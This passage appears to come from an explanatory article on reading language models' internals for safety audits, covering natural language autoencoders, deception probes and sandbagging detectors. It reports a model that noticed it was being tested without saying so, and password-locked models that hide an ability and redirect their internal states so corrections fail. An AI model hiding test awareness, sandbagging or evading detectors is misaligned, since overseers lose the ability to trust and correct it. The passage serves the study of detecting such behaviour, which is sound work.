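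One such tool is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic researchers describe in the company's online research journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread. One part turns an activation into a written description, and another uses that description to approximate the activation. The researchers train both parts together, rewarding accurate reconstruction. When they used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model detected that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. They confirmed these findings with other methods.

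Reading a model's internals doesn't disturb the network, so it triggers no self-repair and there is no intervention strength to get wrong. But the resulting descriptions can still be false, because training rewards descriptions that allow good reconstruction, whether or not they are true. Linear probes, a simpler way to read internals, had mixed success in Taylor and colleagues' contest. Probes for deception responded to Cedar on many tasks but missed Oak, and harmless habits such as double negatives set off false alarms. Le and colleagues' sandbagging direction, used as a detector, recognised the same kind of lock almost perfectly on new subjects but did no better than chance on sandbagging that had come about in a different way.

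Even an accurate reading would show only that the model represents something, not that its behaviour depends on it. For example, a model may represent that it is being tested but behave well for unrelated reasons. Checking whether the behaviour depends on the signal requires changing the signal, which again raises the problems of how much to change it and what to replace it with.

Measuring a model's internal state can help check whether such an intervention worked, provided the measurement is taken far enough downstream. Le and colleagues found this in models that hid an ability unless given a password and had been trained further to redirect their internal states whenever the password was missing. A fixed correction restored the state along the direction that controlled the lock, with an error of about 1%, so a measurement at that point would have suggested success. But the hidden ability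 did not return, apparently because later layers redirected the state again.
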